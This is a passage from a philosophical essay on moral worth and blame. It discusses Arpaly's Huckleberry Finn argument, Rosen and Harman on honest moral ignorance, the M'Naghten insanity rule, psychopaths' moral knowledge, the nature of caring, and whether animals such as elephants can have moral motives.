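A more modest proposal is that wanting to do right earns only partial credit. Arpaly accepts that partial credit exists. She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that somebody liked his work. Telling him is right, but she would have said it even if it had been false, and that would have been wrong. It would be harsh to give her no more credit than Kant's grocer, because kindness is part of what morality is about. If kindness can earn partial credit even though it sometimes leads to wrongdoing, perhaps the desire to do right can too.

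Arpaly's answer uses deliberately crude numbers. Suppose that morality is 40 per cent benevolence, 30 per cent respect for people's autonomy and 30 per cent fairness. Someone who cares about these things in these proportions earns full credit. Now suppose that someone else's motivation is 40 per cent benevolence, 20 per cent respect for autonomy, 20 per cent fairness and 20 per cent a desire to do whatever morality requires. Arpaly calls this desire a "wild card", because what it leads to depends on what the person believes. If this person comes to think that morality demands racial purity, she will balance racial purity against kindness and fairness, and will sometimes do wrong as a result. If she is to blame for this, her mixture of motives doesn't earn full credit. If she isn't to blame, only her false moral belief can excuse her, and if a false moral belief can excuse her, then by the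 fourth step Huck's false moral belief deprives him of credit.

This assumes that a motive can earn partial credit only by belonging to some mixture that earns full credit. But a motive could also earn partial credit on its own, by being good but not the best. Deirdre would then be the better model, and what Diana did before she met the teacher would still have more moral worth than the grocer's honest pricing. Since Arpaly concedes that a motive can earn partial credit and still lead to blameworthy acts, it is hard to see what rules this out. Isserow can't accept this compromise, though, because she thinks the two motives are equally good.

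We might also say that Diana and Deirdre deserve two different kinds of esteem. Arpaly replies that they can't both be reacting to the teacher as a perfectly good person would. Followers of Aristotle may answer that a perfectly good person is too wise to acquire a false moral belief. But Arpaly's comparison with strength and money suggests that she thinks a good person can be wrong.

Anyone in hiding would rather live next door to Deirdre, but this is partly because the teacher was wrong. If both women had started with Schmuck Finn's feelings and a better teacher had told them the truth, only Diana would have changed her behaviour. Which of them does better depends on whether a person's concerns or her beliefs are more reliable, and this varies from person to person.

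### Are praise and blame symmetrical?

The second pill case is weaker evidence for the fourth step than it looks. If Eve gives Sasha the vitamins only because she likes watching him swallow purple pills, she deserves no credit, no matter what she believes about them. To test the step, we need a case in which someone has a creditworthy motive but loses credit because of a false belief. Factual mistakes don't easily provide one. If Eve thinks the pill is simply poison, she can't be giving it to Sasha *because* it will do him good, so her mistake keeps her from having the right motive. Ted's mistake about alcohol doesn't keep him from having the right motive, since he can see that a drink will help Clarissa and buys it for that reason.

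Arpaly could agree with all of this, since a supporter of the features view ought to say it. Her fourth step addresses people who think moral ignorance *does* excuse, but their reason for excusing people may not carry over to praise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers widely accept that a person is directly to blame for an act only if we could reasonably have expected her to avoid it. Praise doesn't seem to have a matching condition. Nobody could reasonably have expected a boy with Huck's upbringing to protect Jim, and that makes us admire Huck more.

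So someone could consistently excuse the honest wrongdoer, because blaming him would be unfair, and still praise Huck, because praising Huck is unfair to nobody. Arpaly says she doesn't need praise and blame to be symmetrical in every way, and she doubts that the asymmetries other philosophers have proposed would affect her argument. But this asymmetry would affect it, which makes the fourth step the least secure of the eight.

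### Honest moral ignorance

A second version of the argument, which Arpaly calls the sequel, is about blame. In it, an honest Nazi steals from a Polish prisoner because he believes this is permissible. If the desire to do right gives acts moral worth, his honest belief excuses him. But if concern for what makes acts right gives them moral worth, Huck earns credit although he honestly believes he is doing wrong, and by the same symmetry as before, the Nazi's honest belief doesn't excuse him.

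Perhaps no Nazis were honestly mistaken about morality. Arpaly finds it quite believable that they talked themselves into their views out of anger, pride or fear, since most of them grew up with other opinions and heard plenty of arguments against the new ones. But she thinks some moral ignorance is honest. Kant believed that masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because everyone he knew believed it too and he never heard anybody question it. Even if people can discover moral truths just by thinking, their moral mistakes can be honest. People can also discover truths about probability by thinking, yet many still expect a coin that has come up heads five times to come up tails next, although they have no wish to get it wrong.

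Some moral ignorance that looks honest may still be convenient for the person who has it. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, discusses Michele Moody-Adams's point that a whole privileged group can fail to see that its practices are wrong because its members don't want to see it. That may well be true of many slaveholders, but it is harder to believe of Kant, who gained nothing from his belief that masturbation is wrong.

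### Rosen and the Sumerian lord

Gideon Rosen thinks that honest moral ignorance exists and that it excuses people from blame. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, notes that he later developed into several papers, Rosen (1999) starts with factual ignorance. Ed is out walking and trespasses on private land without knowing it. He is to blame if he ignored clear signs, but not if he looked out for signs and missed them, even though he could have checked the property records first. Rosen concludes that Ed's blame depends on whether he did what we can require of an ordinarily careful person, not on whether he could have found out.

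He then describes an ordinary lord in ancient Sumer, who buys and sells slaves and splits up their families. The lord knows what slavery is like for the slaves, and everyone around him agrees that it is a terrible misfortune, but nobody has ever suggested that it is wrong to own them. Rosen's argument about him runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
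2. This is as true of moral ignorance as of factual ignorance.
3. A person is to blame for being ignorant only if he failed to take some step that he ought to have taken to find out.
4. The lord took all the steps that we can reasonably require. He would have had to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.
5. So he isn't to blame for keeping slaves, although it was wrong.

Few of us resent ancient Sumerians, so Rosen adds a more recent and familiar case. In 1952 an American father named Smith saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is how to treat girls. His daughters will naturally resent it later, and he should apologise. But Rosen thinks Smith has a good defence, even if it would be unseemly for him to use it. He should regret what he did without blaming himself, like a careful driver who has injured a pedestrian.

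This conclusion applies widely. Suppose Smith neglected to think about his daughters' education and did not know that he ought to think about it. Then he is to blame for the neglect only if he is to blame for this further ignorance, and so on. We can stop only when we reach something he did while knowing he shouldn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions from philosophers who accept this. Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that such knowing failures are rare, so most of the people we blame are not blameworthy. Rosen thinks that they are very hard to identify, so we seldom know whether anyone is blameworthy.

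### Harman's reply

Elizabeth Harman thinks that Rosen draws the wrong lesson from cases of factual ignorance. In her example, Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking that it is sugar, and isn't to blame for poisoning him. But suppose that Alice thinks there is a fifty per cent chance that the white powder is cyanide and spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that she is poisoning Bob, yet she is clearly to blame. Harman infers that ignorance alone doesn't excuse anyone, and that at most a false belief does.

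Harman then asks why Anne's false belief excuses her. Rosen's explanation is that Anne would have been doing nothing wrong if her belief had been true. Harman thinks Anne is excused because she has no idea that she is putting anyone in danger, so nothing she knows or believes could make her blameworthy. Rosen's explanation also excuses the slaveholder, who would be doing nothing wrong if slavery were permissible. But Harman thinks the slaveholder's knowledge that he is enslaving people is enough to make him blameworthy.

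Harman herself thinks that we have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths relevant to what we do, and that we can violate it without having been careless or dishonest. Arpaly lists her among those who think that moral ignorance always involves shenanigans, but Harman's main examples are people whose ignorance involves none. One is a ruthless businessman who worries about his brother's criticism, discusses it with him at length and sincerely concludes that his methods are acceptable. Another grew up in a Mafia family, believes that he owes nothing to outsiders and kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection. Harman suggests that such people are blameworthy because they care too little about what matters morally, and that having false moral beliefs is one way of caring too little.

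It may seem unfair to blame the Mafia killer for a belief he formed honestly. Harman thinks that people who know the non-moral facts usually have enough evidence to see that they are doing wrong, though she doesn't argue for this. If some don't, she would still blame them and call it bad moral luck that their circumstances made them bad people in some respects. Levy's objection to views of this kind is that being bad differs from being blameworthy. A person might have an ugly character through no fault of his own, and we can judge him harshly without holding him responsible for it.

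Harman's explanation of Anne's case is at least as good as Rosen's, so Rosen can't establish that moral ignorance excuses just by pointing out that factual ignorance does. But her explanation doesn't show that the Sumerian lord is blameworthy either. Harman relies mainly on the judgement that people like the businessman and the killer are to blame, and she acknowledges that she hasn't argued independently for her view. That judgement is very plausible for the killer, who can see what he is doing to the shopkeeper, but less plausible for Smith, whose daughters may have shared his opinion at the time.

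The dispute matters for beings without moral concepts. Such a being never knows that it is doing wrong, so on Rosen's view it is never to blame, unless it is somehow responsible for lacking the concepts. If blame requires only that someone knows what he is doing to others and cares too little about it, a being with no idea of wrongness might be blameworthy. But Harman's examples are all people with moral beliefs, and it would be odd to say that a being incapable of moral beliefs is obliged to hold true ones.

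### The M'Naghten rule

The criminal law excuses some people for not knowing that they were doing wrong. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten set out to shoot the British prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, who he thought wanted to kill him. He killed Peel's secretary, Edward Drummond, instead. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The public was furious, and the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law.

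Their answer became the M'Naghten rule. As vLex's *M'Naghten Rule* summarises it, a defendant is not guilty if, at the time, she was so deranged that she either didn't know what she was doing or didn't know that it was wrong. A man who cuts someone's throat believing he is slicing a loaf satisfies the first condition. A woman who knows she is killing her child, but believes because of her illness that God has made it her duty, may satisfy the second.

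The second part of the rule tests requirement (a), knowledge of whether this particular act is right or wrong, and not requirement (b), a general capacity to judge. A person can easily meet one requirement without the other. The woman who kills her child may know that murder is wrong and judge other people's behaviour well, without knowing that her own act is wrong. If the rule tested her general capacity, she would probably not qualify for the excuse.

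People have often blurred this distinction. According to Casemine's *M'Naghten Rules*, Lord Chief Justice Tindal asked the jury at M'Naghten's trial whether the prisoner's mind was working well enough for him to realise that he was doing "a wrong or wicked act". This mentions a general capacity, but only as a means of knowing something about one act. Five years later, a reviewer of *Baron Rolfe's Charge to the Jury* in a journal of psychological medicine described the judges' test as whether the accused was conscious of "the difference between right and wrong" at the time. That sounds much more like a general capacity, though the judges themselves had thought it more accurate to ask about the particular act with which the accused was charged.

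Rosen thinks the traditional insanity tests apply a restricted version of his own principle. Someone whose moral ignorance comes from a mental disease is plausibly not to blame for being ignorant, so he isn't to blame for what he does. A sane Sumerian lord, or Harman's Mafia killer, could be just as ignorant, but the M'Naghten rule wouldn't excuse him. This doesn't prove that Rosen is wrong about them, since a legal system has good practical reasons not to acquit everybody who sincerely disagrees with it. "Wrong" in the rule could also mean "against the law", and a person can know that something is illegal without having a view on whether it is immoral.

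Lawyers and doctors have criticised the M'Naghten rule since the nineteenth century, and many American states rejected it, according to a note in Justia's *M'Naghten's Case*. As worded, the rule excuses a defendant whose illness prevents him from knowing that he is doing wrong, but not one who knows this and is incapable of caring, which is how some people describe psychopaths.

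## What it is to be aware of a morally relevant feature and to care about it

If a psychopath knows right from wrong and doesn't care, he is almost the reverse of Owen, who cares about the girl in the pond without thinking about right and wrong. To understand either of them, we need to know what caring about something is and how much a person has to notice in order to care about it. The features view raises the same questions, because it gives Owen credit for being moved by the girl's danger, and so he must in some sense be aware of the danger and care about it.

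### Signs, features and reasons

Suppose Owen hears the girl cry out. The cry is a *sign* that she is in danger, and her danger is the *feature* that makes it right to go in. Her danger is also a moral *reason* to help her, whether or not Owen recognises it as one. He might respond to the sound alone, represent the fact that she is in danger, or both represent that fact and think of it as a moral reason.

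The difference between responding to a sign and responding to a feature can be hard to see until the situation changes. A passenger on a night flight is trying to soothe the screaming baby next to him when he finds earplugs in his bag. The earplugs solve his problem if he was moved by the noise, but not if he was moved by the baby's distress. He may have known all along that the baby was unhappy, so his reaction to finding the earplugs shows what moves him and not just what he is aware of. Similarly, Arpaly takes Bennett's Huck to be a squeamish boy who can't bear to see a man in chains, and such a boy might be content to look away.

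We can test what moves Owen by separating the feature, the girl's danger, from its sign, her cry. Suppose she goes under without a sound and a stranger on the bank points to the spot. If Owen still goes in, he isn't just responding to cries. Now suppose nobody is in danger and the cry comes from a radio in the reeds. Owen may well run towards the radio by mistake, but his reaction when he finds out shows what moved him. If he laughs and walks on, it was the supposed danger. If he still can't bear the sound and has to switch it off, the sound was at least part of it.

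If nobody perceives danger directly, Owen might just be responding to a longer list of signs, which includes cries and pointing fingers. If he instead represents the danger, he can also use evidence that is new to him, such as a child's shoe at the edge of broken ice, and he can work out that a rope would help. The more new evidence he can use, the less plausible it is that he relies on a list. No finite number of tests rules out a list completely, though, and there may be intermediate cases in which someone represents the danger only crudely.

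It is much harder to test whether Owen recognises the danger as a moral reason. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a post about her recent work, Arpaly (2015) denies that he has to. She and Timothy Schroeder hold that people can act for reasons without deliberating and without being able to regard anything as a reason. Even in an intellectual conversation, people mostly don't deliberate about what to say next. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of their arguments is that deliberating is itself an action, so if every action done for a reason required deliberation, each deliberation would require an earlier one, and so on for ever. The reviewer finds this inconclusive. The argument also doesn't show that Owen can act for a reason without recognising it as one, because recognising something isn't an action and so doesn't start the same regress.

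Changing the situation doesn't help much here, since Owen would probably go into the water in the same circumstances either way. The difference is more likely to show in what he thinks about other people. If Owen recognises the girl's danger as a moral reason, he can think that a man who strolled past ignored something he should have acted on. But Owen might be angry with the man simply because he wanted the girl to live and the man could have helped. We would have to ask Owen which it is, and a being with no moral concepts couldn't tell us.

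### How much one has to grasp

To grasp that somebody is in pain, a person needs only some idea that others have feelings and some idea of what makes those feelings better or worse. Other morally relevant features, such as autonomy, are harder to grasp. Arpaly describes a mother who runs her adult son's life and can't understand what could be wrong with that, however often people explain it. "But if no one tells you what to do, how will you know?" she asks. She may love her son and be quick to notice when he is unhappy, but she can't respect his autonomy for its own sake because she doesn't know what autonomy is.

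Promises are a harder case for anyone who wants to separate features from moral concepts. A small child can grasp that her brother said he would come and that she is waiting for him. To grasp that he *promised*, she also has to understand that he is still bound if he no longer feels like coming, and that she can release him by saying it doesn't matter, but not just by ceasing to expect him. This is hard to understand without the idea that he owes it to her to come, and owing is very close to duty. Fairness raises the same difficulty. A child can compare two slices of cake without any moral concepts, but equal slices may be unfair if one child baked the cake and the other got in her way. To see which differences matter, a child needs some idea of what people deserve.

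So the features view may give different answers for different parts of morality. A being without moral concepts could perhaps earn credit for relieving someone's pain but not for keeping a promise because it is a promise. How serious this limitation is depends on what morality includes. Arpaly is working towards a view on which morality includes benevolence and fairness, neither of which reduces to the other or to anything else. If that is right, a being that understood only welfare would miss a large part of morality, though it might miss very little if utilitarians are right that only happiness ultimately matters.

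Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), similarly make what an agent must grasp depend on which moral theory is correct. They define *good will* as an intrinsic desire for the right things, thought of in the right way. They suggest that Huck wants everybody to be treated with respect, which here means keeping Jim out of slavery. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, if Huck only wanted never to hand a friend over to the authorities, he would deserve no praise, since handing over a friend who is planning something dreadful can be right. But Clarke's evidence from the rest of the novel makes it hard to believe that Huck wants *everybody* to be treated with respect. If morality is about respect, a person may need a fairly sophisticated concept to earn full credit, even if it isn't the concept of rightness.

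### Seeing what a situation calls for

John McDowell thinks being virtuous is largely a matter of seeing things correctly. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what kindness requires of her in each situation. When she sees that a friend needs comforting, she knows something that a less kind person may not know. McDowell doesn't think anyone could write rules that would let the less kind person work it out. He also thinks the kind person's way of seeing the situation is enough to explain what she does, without adding a separate desire to be kind, because anyone who saw the situation exactly as she does would be moved as she is.

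McDowell's kind person resembles Owen in that she needn't be able to explain herself and may not even have the concept of kindness. But McDowell supposes that she thinks of her action in terms like "the thing to do", and he counts her sensitivity as a form of knowledge, which brings her closer to Ruth. Owen could be virtuous in this sense if, as he waded in, he saw the rescue as what the situation called for, but a being with no idea that anything is ever called for could not be.

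Arpaly separates noticing from caring much more sharply. Her example is Mary, who knows that if she doesn't return a friend's book soon, she will break a promise and cause needless distress. But it is freezing outside, and Mary would like to finish her novel before her birthday, so she doesn't go to the post office. She feels guilty, and she wouldn't commit a serious breach of trust. Arpaly concludes that Mary notices everything relevant and cares about it, but not very much. McDowell would have to say that Mary doesn't see the situation quite as a more reliable friend would. He may be right, but it is hard to say what she has missed. If the only difference is that the other friend would have gone to the post office, saying that Mary sees less adds nothing.

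In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone is unaware of a morally relevant feature or doesn't care about it. Arpaly compares this to wondering whether one's spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't mind it. Often it is a bit of both, because people who don't care about something tend to stop noticing it.

Alison Hills asks for more than McDowell does. She describes *moral understanding* as a group of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation of why it is right and give one in her own words. She can also draw the moral conclusion from the facts herself, both in this case and in similar cases where the facts differ slightly. Priya, whose aunt told her to break her promise and let her brother know how ill their father was, has none of these abilities. If her brother and father had made up years ago, the reason for breaking the promise would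 be gone. Priya could see this for herself if she understood the reason, but because she doesn't, she would have to ask her aunt again.

Like Arpaly, Hills wants people to act for the reasons that make their acts right. But she also wants them to recognise those reasons as moral ones, so neither a being without moral concepts nor Huck can meet her standard. Her requirement that people be able to explain themselves seems too strong for moral credit, because plenty of kind and sensible people can't explain well why they did something. The ability to get the next case right is a more plausible requirement, and is close to what Cunningham calls knowing how to respond to reasons. Someone could have this ability to some extent without moral concepts, since Owen shows a modest version of it when he ignores the radio and goes in after the silent girl.

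### What caring is

For Arpaly, caring about something is a form of desire. In her 2002 account, people care about morality if they have an intrinsic desire that everyone, themselves included, should do what is in fact moral. An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake. She doesn't choose a theory of desire there, but she suggests that we can usually recognise how deeply people care by their emotions, by what they notice and by what it takes to stop them.

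If Owen cares about people's safety, he will probably be shaken by the girl's narrow escape, and angry when he learns that the council took down the fence. He will be quicker than others to notice a child's head among the reeds, as a bird-lover notices a bird on the roof, and cold water alone will not stop him from going in to help. Arpaly calls these signs of caring only modestly reliable. A thirsty woman may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends, although she cares far more about her friends.

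Behaviour can be just as misleading. Arpaly imagines Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. He looks devoted to his students, but if he follows his work ethic so blindly that he would have been as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory, his record doesn't reflect particularly well on him. Flaubert's Madame Bovary, recovering from the end of an affair, sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, then loses interest when the next lover comes along. She feels and acts like someone who cares about the poor, but Arpaly thinks she is in love with the romance of being good. Yet a concern needn't last long to be deep. A previously indifferent teacher who had a genuine change of heart a few months ago may care about his students as much as Steve seemed to. We wait to see whether the change lasts because we can't observe directly how much he cares.

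*In Praise of Desire* offers a theory of what causes these signs. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that an intrinsic desire is a brain state that commonly causes impulses to act, feelings, and effects on attention and learning. For example, someone who badly wants to talk to you is less likely to forget your phone number. The desire can exist even when some of its usual effects are missing, which helps explain how a severely depressed person can still care about her friends although she feels very little.

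They hold that to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. In humans and many other animals, this brain system runs on dopamine. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means that neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. Part of their evidence is that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act.

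The reviewer's main worry is addiction. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so an addict's desire for them can grow without limit, even when they bring little pleasure. A parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine seems to want the drug far more than the children's safety. If we judge people by their desires, that looks about as bad as anything could. Yet most of us would think even worse of a parent who left them there to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit drives much of what addicts do, and that their cravings are out of proportion to what they really desire. The reviewer doubts both claims, because cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it becomes a habit, and a strong craving may just be what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like.

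The reviewer also suggests that there may be two kinds of intrinsic desire, one from the reward system and another from people's judgements about what would be best. If so, Ruth's desire to do right could be a different sort of state from Owen's concern for the girl. The features view is compatible with this, because it requires caring to be more stable than a passing impulse and to have typical effects on what people feel, notice and do, but doesn't require every desire to work the same way or to involve dopamine.

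### Weighing one concern against another

Marta has promised to meet her friend Leo at the station at six and help him carry his boxes home. On the way she finds a cyclist lying by an empty road with a broken leg. She has no phone. Staying with the cyclist until a car comes means breaking her promise, but it is clearly the right thing to do. Does she need to think that staying is right overall, or is it enough that she cares about both people in the right proportion?

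In an easy case like this, the second seems to be enough, and Marta never has to ask herself which act is right. She wants to keep her word, but she wants much more to help the cyclist, so she stays. She still cares about the promise, so she keeps looking at her watch and apologises to Leo afterwards. If the cyclist had only grazed his knee and Leo had been waiting for a lift to hospital, she would have called out something friendly and hurried on.

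But this takes more than two desires of fixed strength. Marta's concern for the cyclist has to vary with how badly he is hurt, and her concern for the promise with how much depends on it. Some facts also change whether a consideration counts at all. If Leo tricked her into promising, the promise may have no weight. McDowell doubts that any formula could capture this. On his view, a virtuous person sees which of the relevant facts matters most here, and this explains which of her concerns she acts on. That sounds right about Marta, but it leaves open whether she sees what she ought to do or only that an injured man needs her more than Leo does.

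The problem also depends on which moral theory is correct. If only happiness matters, Marta needs only one concern, and she can resolve the conflict by estimating which act will produce more happiness. If Arpaly is right that fairness and benevolence have no common basis, Marta needs at least two concerns, and she couldn't balance them correctly by caring about any single thing.

A desire to do what is right overall doesn't guarantee the right balance either. Portmore imagines two surgeons, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die painlessly today unless they operate. Only Slice can cut and only Patch can stitch, and if just one turns up, the patient will die in agony. Both want him dead, and each knows that the other will go golfing with her husband whatever happens. Each has promised her own husband a game. Since neither can save the patient alone, the right thing for each is to go golfing,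 and each goes because it is right. Portmore thinks they do right by accident, because each would have gone golfing even if the other had been willing to operate, and that would have been wrong.

One could reply that the surgeons don't act from duty, since they had already decided to golf regardless. But Portmore tells the same story about surgeons who care about whatever feature makes acts right, and he rejects the features view too, if it means caring about features of *acts*. He instead requires people to value whatever ultimately matters, presumably including the patient, in the right way and exactly as much as it deserves. Marta comes close to this, although hardly anybody values everything *exactly* as much as it deserves. If she cares slightly too much about punctuality but still stays with the cyclist without hesitation, she should still get credit.

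Ordinary affection is a harder case. Marta loves Leo and has never met the cyclist. If Leo would be heartbroken and the cyclist's injury were less serious, her love might lead her to favor Leo when she shouldn't. A person who can ask "am I being fair to this man?" can correct for that. Someone who has only her concerns can get such a case right if those concerns happen to be well proportioned, but she can't check whether they are. Thinking about what is right overall therefore seems more important for correcting one's concerns than for acting on them when they are already well proportioned.

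### Psychopaths and the rules

Clinicians use a checklist to assess how closely someone fits the description of a psychopath. Ramplin and Ayob describe such people as typically charming on the surface, but manipulative, remorseless and lacking in empathy. If psychopaths understand morality perfectly well but are unmoved by it, they show that a person can have moral knowledge without any moral concern.

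The best-known evidence comes from the *moral/conventional task*, which psychologists designed for children. A child hears about misdeeds and says whether each would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting isn't, whatever the teacher says. They treat the rule against talking as conventional and the rule against hitting as moral. Researchers also ask how serious each misdeed is and why it is wrong, and they expect people to justify moral rules by the harm to victims.

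James Blair suggested that humans have a mechanism that makes signs of distress inhibit violence, much as some animals stop attacking a rival that shows submission. He thought that children need this mechanism to learn the moral/conventional distinction, and that psychopaths may lack it. In 1995 he gave the task to ten psychopathic inmates and ten other inmates. The psychopaths mostly failed to draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why something was wrong. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Someone who doesn't see what is special about hurting people should instead treat hitting like talking in class, as acceptable if the teacher says so.

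Blair's explanation was that the inmates wanted to be released, and so were trying to show that they now took all rules seriously. This is plausible, but if they were trying to impress him, their answers are weak evidence of what they believed. Levy mentions another interpretation, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral. The study included just ten psychopaths, so it could support only a tentative conclusion in any case.

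In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to make a good impression. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told participants that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked them to identify those acts, so nobody could look reformed by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

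Levy argues that whereas Blair asked the inmates what they themselves thought, the 2012 study in effect tested whether participants knew what normal people would think. An anthropologist could do very well on such a test about a society whose morality she rejects. The participants also knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, which helped them. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out how other people use moral words. But the shallow-emotion component of psychopathy predicted worse answers, which gives Blair's theory some support.

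Levy's objection is good, but it doesn't rescue Blair's finding. It leaves open whether psychopaths accept the moral judgements they can predict. Later studies try to separate accepting from predicting, mostly with ordinary people who vary in psychopathic traits. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in America in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both kinds of answer. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), researchers gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked both whether a harmful act for a good end was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. That fits the idea of knowing without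 caring, although the students were answering questions about imaginary choices.

The task is a doubtful measure of moral knowledge. Levy points out that pinching someone breaks a moral rule but is probably less serious than blocking a motorway ramp at rush hour. Boxers can give each other permission to punch. People who think morality consists of God's commands make it depend on an authority, yet they clearly have moral beliefs. A psychopath who fails the task might therefore still know a lot about morality.

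### Whether psychopaths are to blame

Philosophers who would exempt psychopaths from responsibility often compare them to colour-blind people. As Ramplin and Ayob report, these philosophers claim that psychopaths are blind to moral reasons. They think it would be unfair to blame someone for ignoring what he cannot see. Others reply that a psychopath knows the law forbids assault, and that this knowledge is enough for at least some responsibility. A third group holds that people are to blame for the attitudes their acts express, and that a psychopath who hurts someone to get what he wants expresses complete disregard for that person.

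The third position is the natural one for the features view, which judges people by their concern for what matters. Arpaly holds that a profound indifference to moral reasons, of the kind that lets someone kill for profit, is much worse than a taste for mild unkindness. But Levy uses her framework to defend psychopaths. He thinks an act has less moral content if the agent never registers the moral reasons against it than if he registers them and sets them aside. Suppose a psychopath in a slave-owning society can't be bothered to join the hunt for a runaway. He breaks a local rule and happens to do right, but he deserves no credit, because the runaway's interests meant nothing to him. Levy argues that breaking a rule against hurting people looks just the same to this man, so he deserves little blame for it.

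The argument works only if psychopaths fail to register what is bad about the harm they do. Levy quotes a rapist who recognised that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he doesn't know that his victims' fear is horrible for them, he is unaware of a feature that makes his act wrong, and doesn't merely lack the thought that this feature is a moral reason. If he does know but doesn't care, he has all the awareness that the features view requires of Owen, and it is hard to see why his indifference should excuse him.

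Levy also argues that many psychopaths have trouble grasping what a person is. People have plans that stretch over years, and killing or injuring them wrecks those plans. Levy thinks that to understand this, one must vividly imagine oneself in the past and the future, which many psychopaths do badly. One prisoner had four careers in mind, including surgery and flying planes, but wasn't qualified for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy reasons that if such psychopaths can't conceive of a life as something with a future, they can't intend the special harm of taking a life, and so they deserve less blame for killing than other murderers do.

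The evidence for this further claim is thin, because someone can make absurd plans for himself and still understand that his victim wants to go home to her children. Levy accepts that psychopathic traits may come in degrees, in which case blame should come in degrees too. He also restricts the argument to psychopaths who are bad at planning. Some psychopaths pursue careers successfully for years, and they seem to understand well enough what it is to have plans.

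## Animals and young children

Owen, Ted and Huckleberry Finn all have moral concepts, whether or not they use them. To test requirement (c), that a moral agent must have moral concepts, we need beings that care about others but have no concept of right or wrong. Some animals and very young children may be like this.

Rowlands (2012) opens *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a summary of his book on whether animals can be moral, with Eleanor, a dying elephant who can no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, helps her up and gently pushes her to make her walk. When Eleanor falls again, Grace cries out, tries again to lift her and stays beside her for an hour. If Grace were human, we would readily say that she felt compassion. Rowlands argues only that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out Grace having one, and he doesn't claim to know what she felt.

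Such a motive would make Grace a moral subject in Rowlands's sense, but not a moral agent. He separates the two because someone can have a motive without deserving praise for acting on it. Suppose his wife has secretly hypnotised him so that he feels an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire motivates him, but he deserves no praise for mopping.

According to Rowlands, animals' moral motives are emotions. If Smith is indignant because he believes Jones snubbed him, his indignation is mistaken if she didn't, and misplaced if she did but was within her rights. It is therefore appropriate only if the moral claim that Jones wronged him is true. Rowlands calls an emotion *morally laden* if it is misplaced unless some moral claim is true. An individual can have such an emotion without being able to think of that claim. So Grace's distress could be morally laden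 if it is appropriate only because Eleanor's suffering is bad, even though Grace can't think "this is bad".

We can tell from this when an emotion is appropriate, but not what Grace is responding to. She might be upset by Eleanor's suffering, or just by the strange sight of a matriarch lying on the ground. She would resemble Owen only in the first case.

### Whether a moral being must be able to reflect

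Many philosophers would deny that Grace has a moral motive even if she does feel for Eleanor. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian whom Rowlands quotes, says that an animal is aware of what it fears or wants, but a rational being is also aware *that* it fears or wants something. It can therefore ask whether it should act as it feels inclined to. Aristotle similarly held that a virtuous person knows what she is doing and chooses it for its own sake. Rowlands reconstructs the reasoning behind this demand roughly as follows:

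1. A motive is a moral one only if its owner ought to follow it or ought to resist it.
2. Nobody ought to do what she can't do, so she must have some control over the motive.
3. Only a being that can reflect on its motives has control over them.
4. Animals can't reflect on their motives.
5. So animals have no moral motives.

He tests this on two imaginary people. Myshkin, named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, hates to see people suffer, delights in their happiness and helps them whenever he can, but he is unable to ask himself whether his feelings or actions are right. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, asks this all the time and nearly always answers correctly. Suppose Marlow concludes that Myshkin feels and does exactly what he ought to. Suppose also that a reliable unconscious process makes Myshkin's feelings fit the situation, so he doesn't get this right by accident.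 The main difference left is that Marlow knows what his reasons are and can decide whether to act on them.

Rowlands replies that Marlow's decisions have causes too. If Marlow were a guard at Abu Ghraib, he might come to approve of motives that he would condemn at home, under influences that he hardly notices. Even without such influences, something causes him to judge his motives as he does. If Myshkin is at the mercy of his motives, then Marlow is at the mercy of his judgements about his motives, and a further layer of judgement would raise the same problem. Rowlands calls the belief that reflection escapes this problem the "miracle-of-the-meta", according to *Can Animals be Moral?*, Wisnewski's (2014) review of the book.

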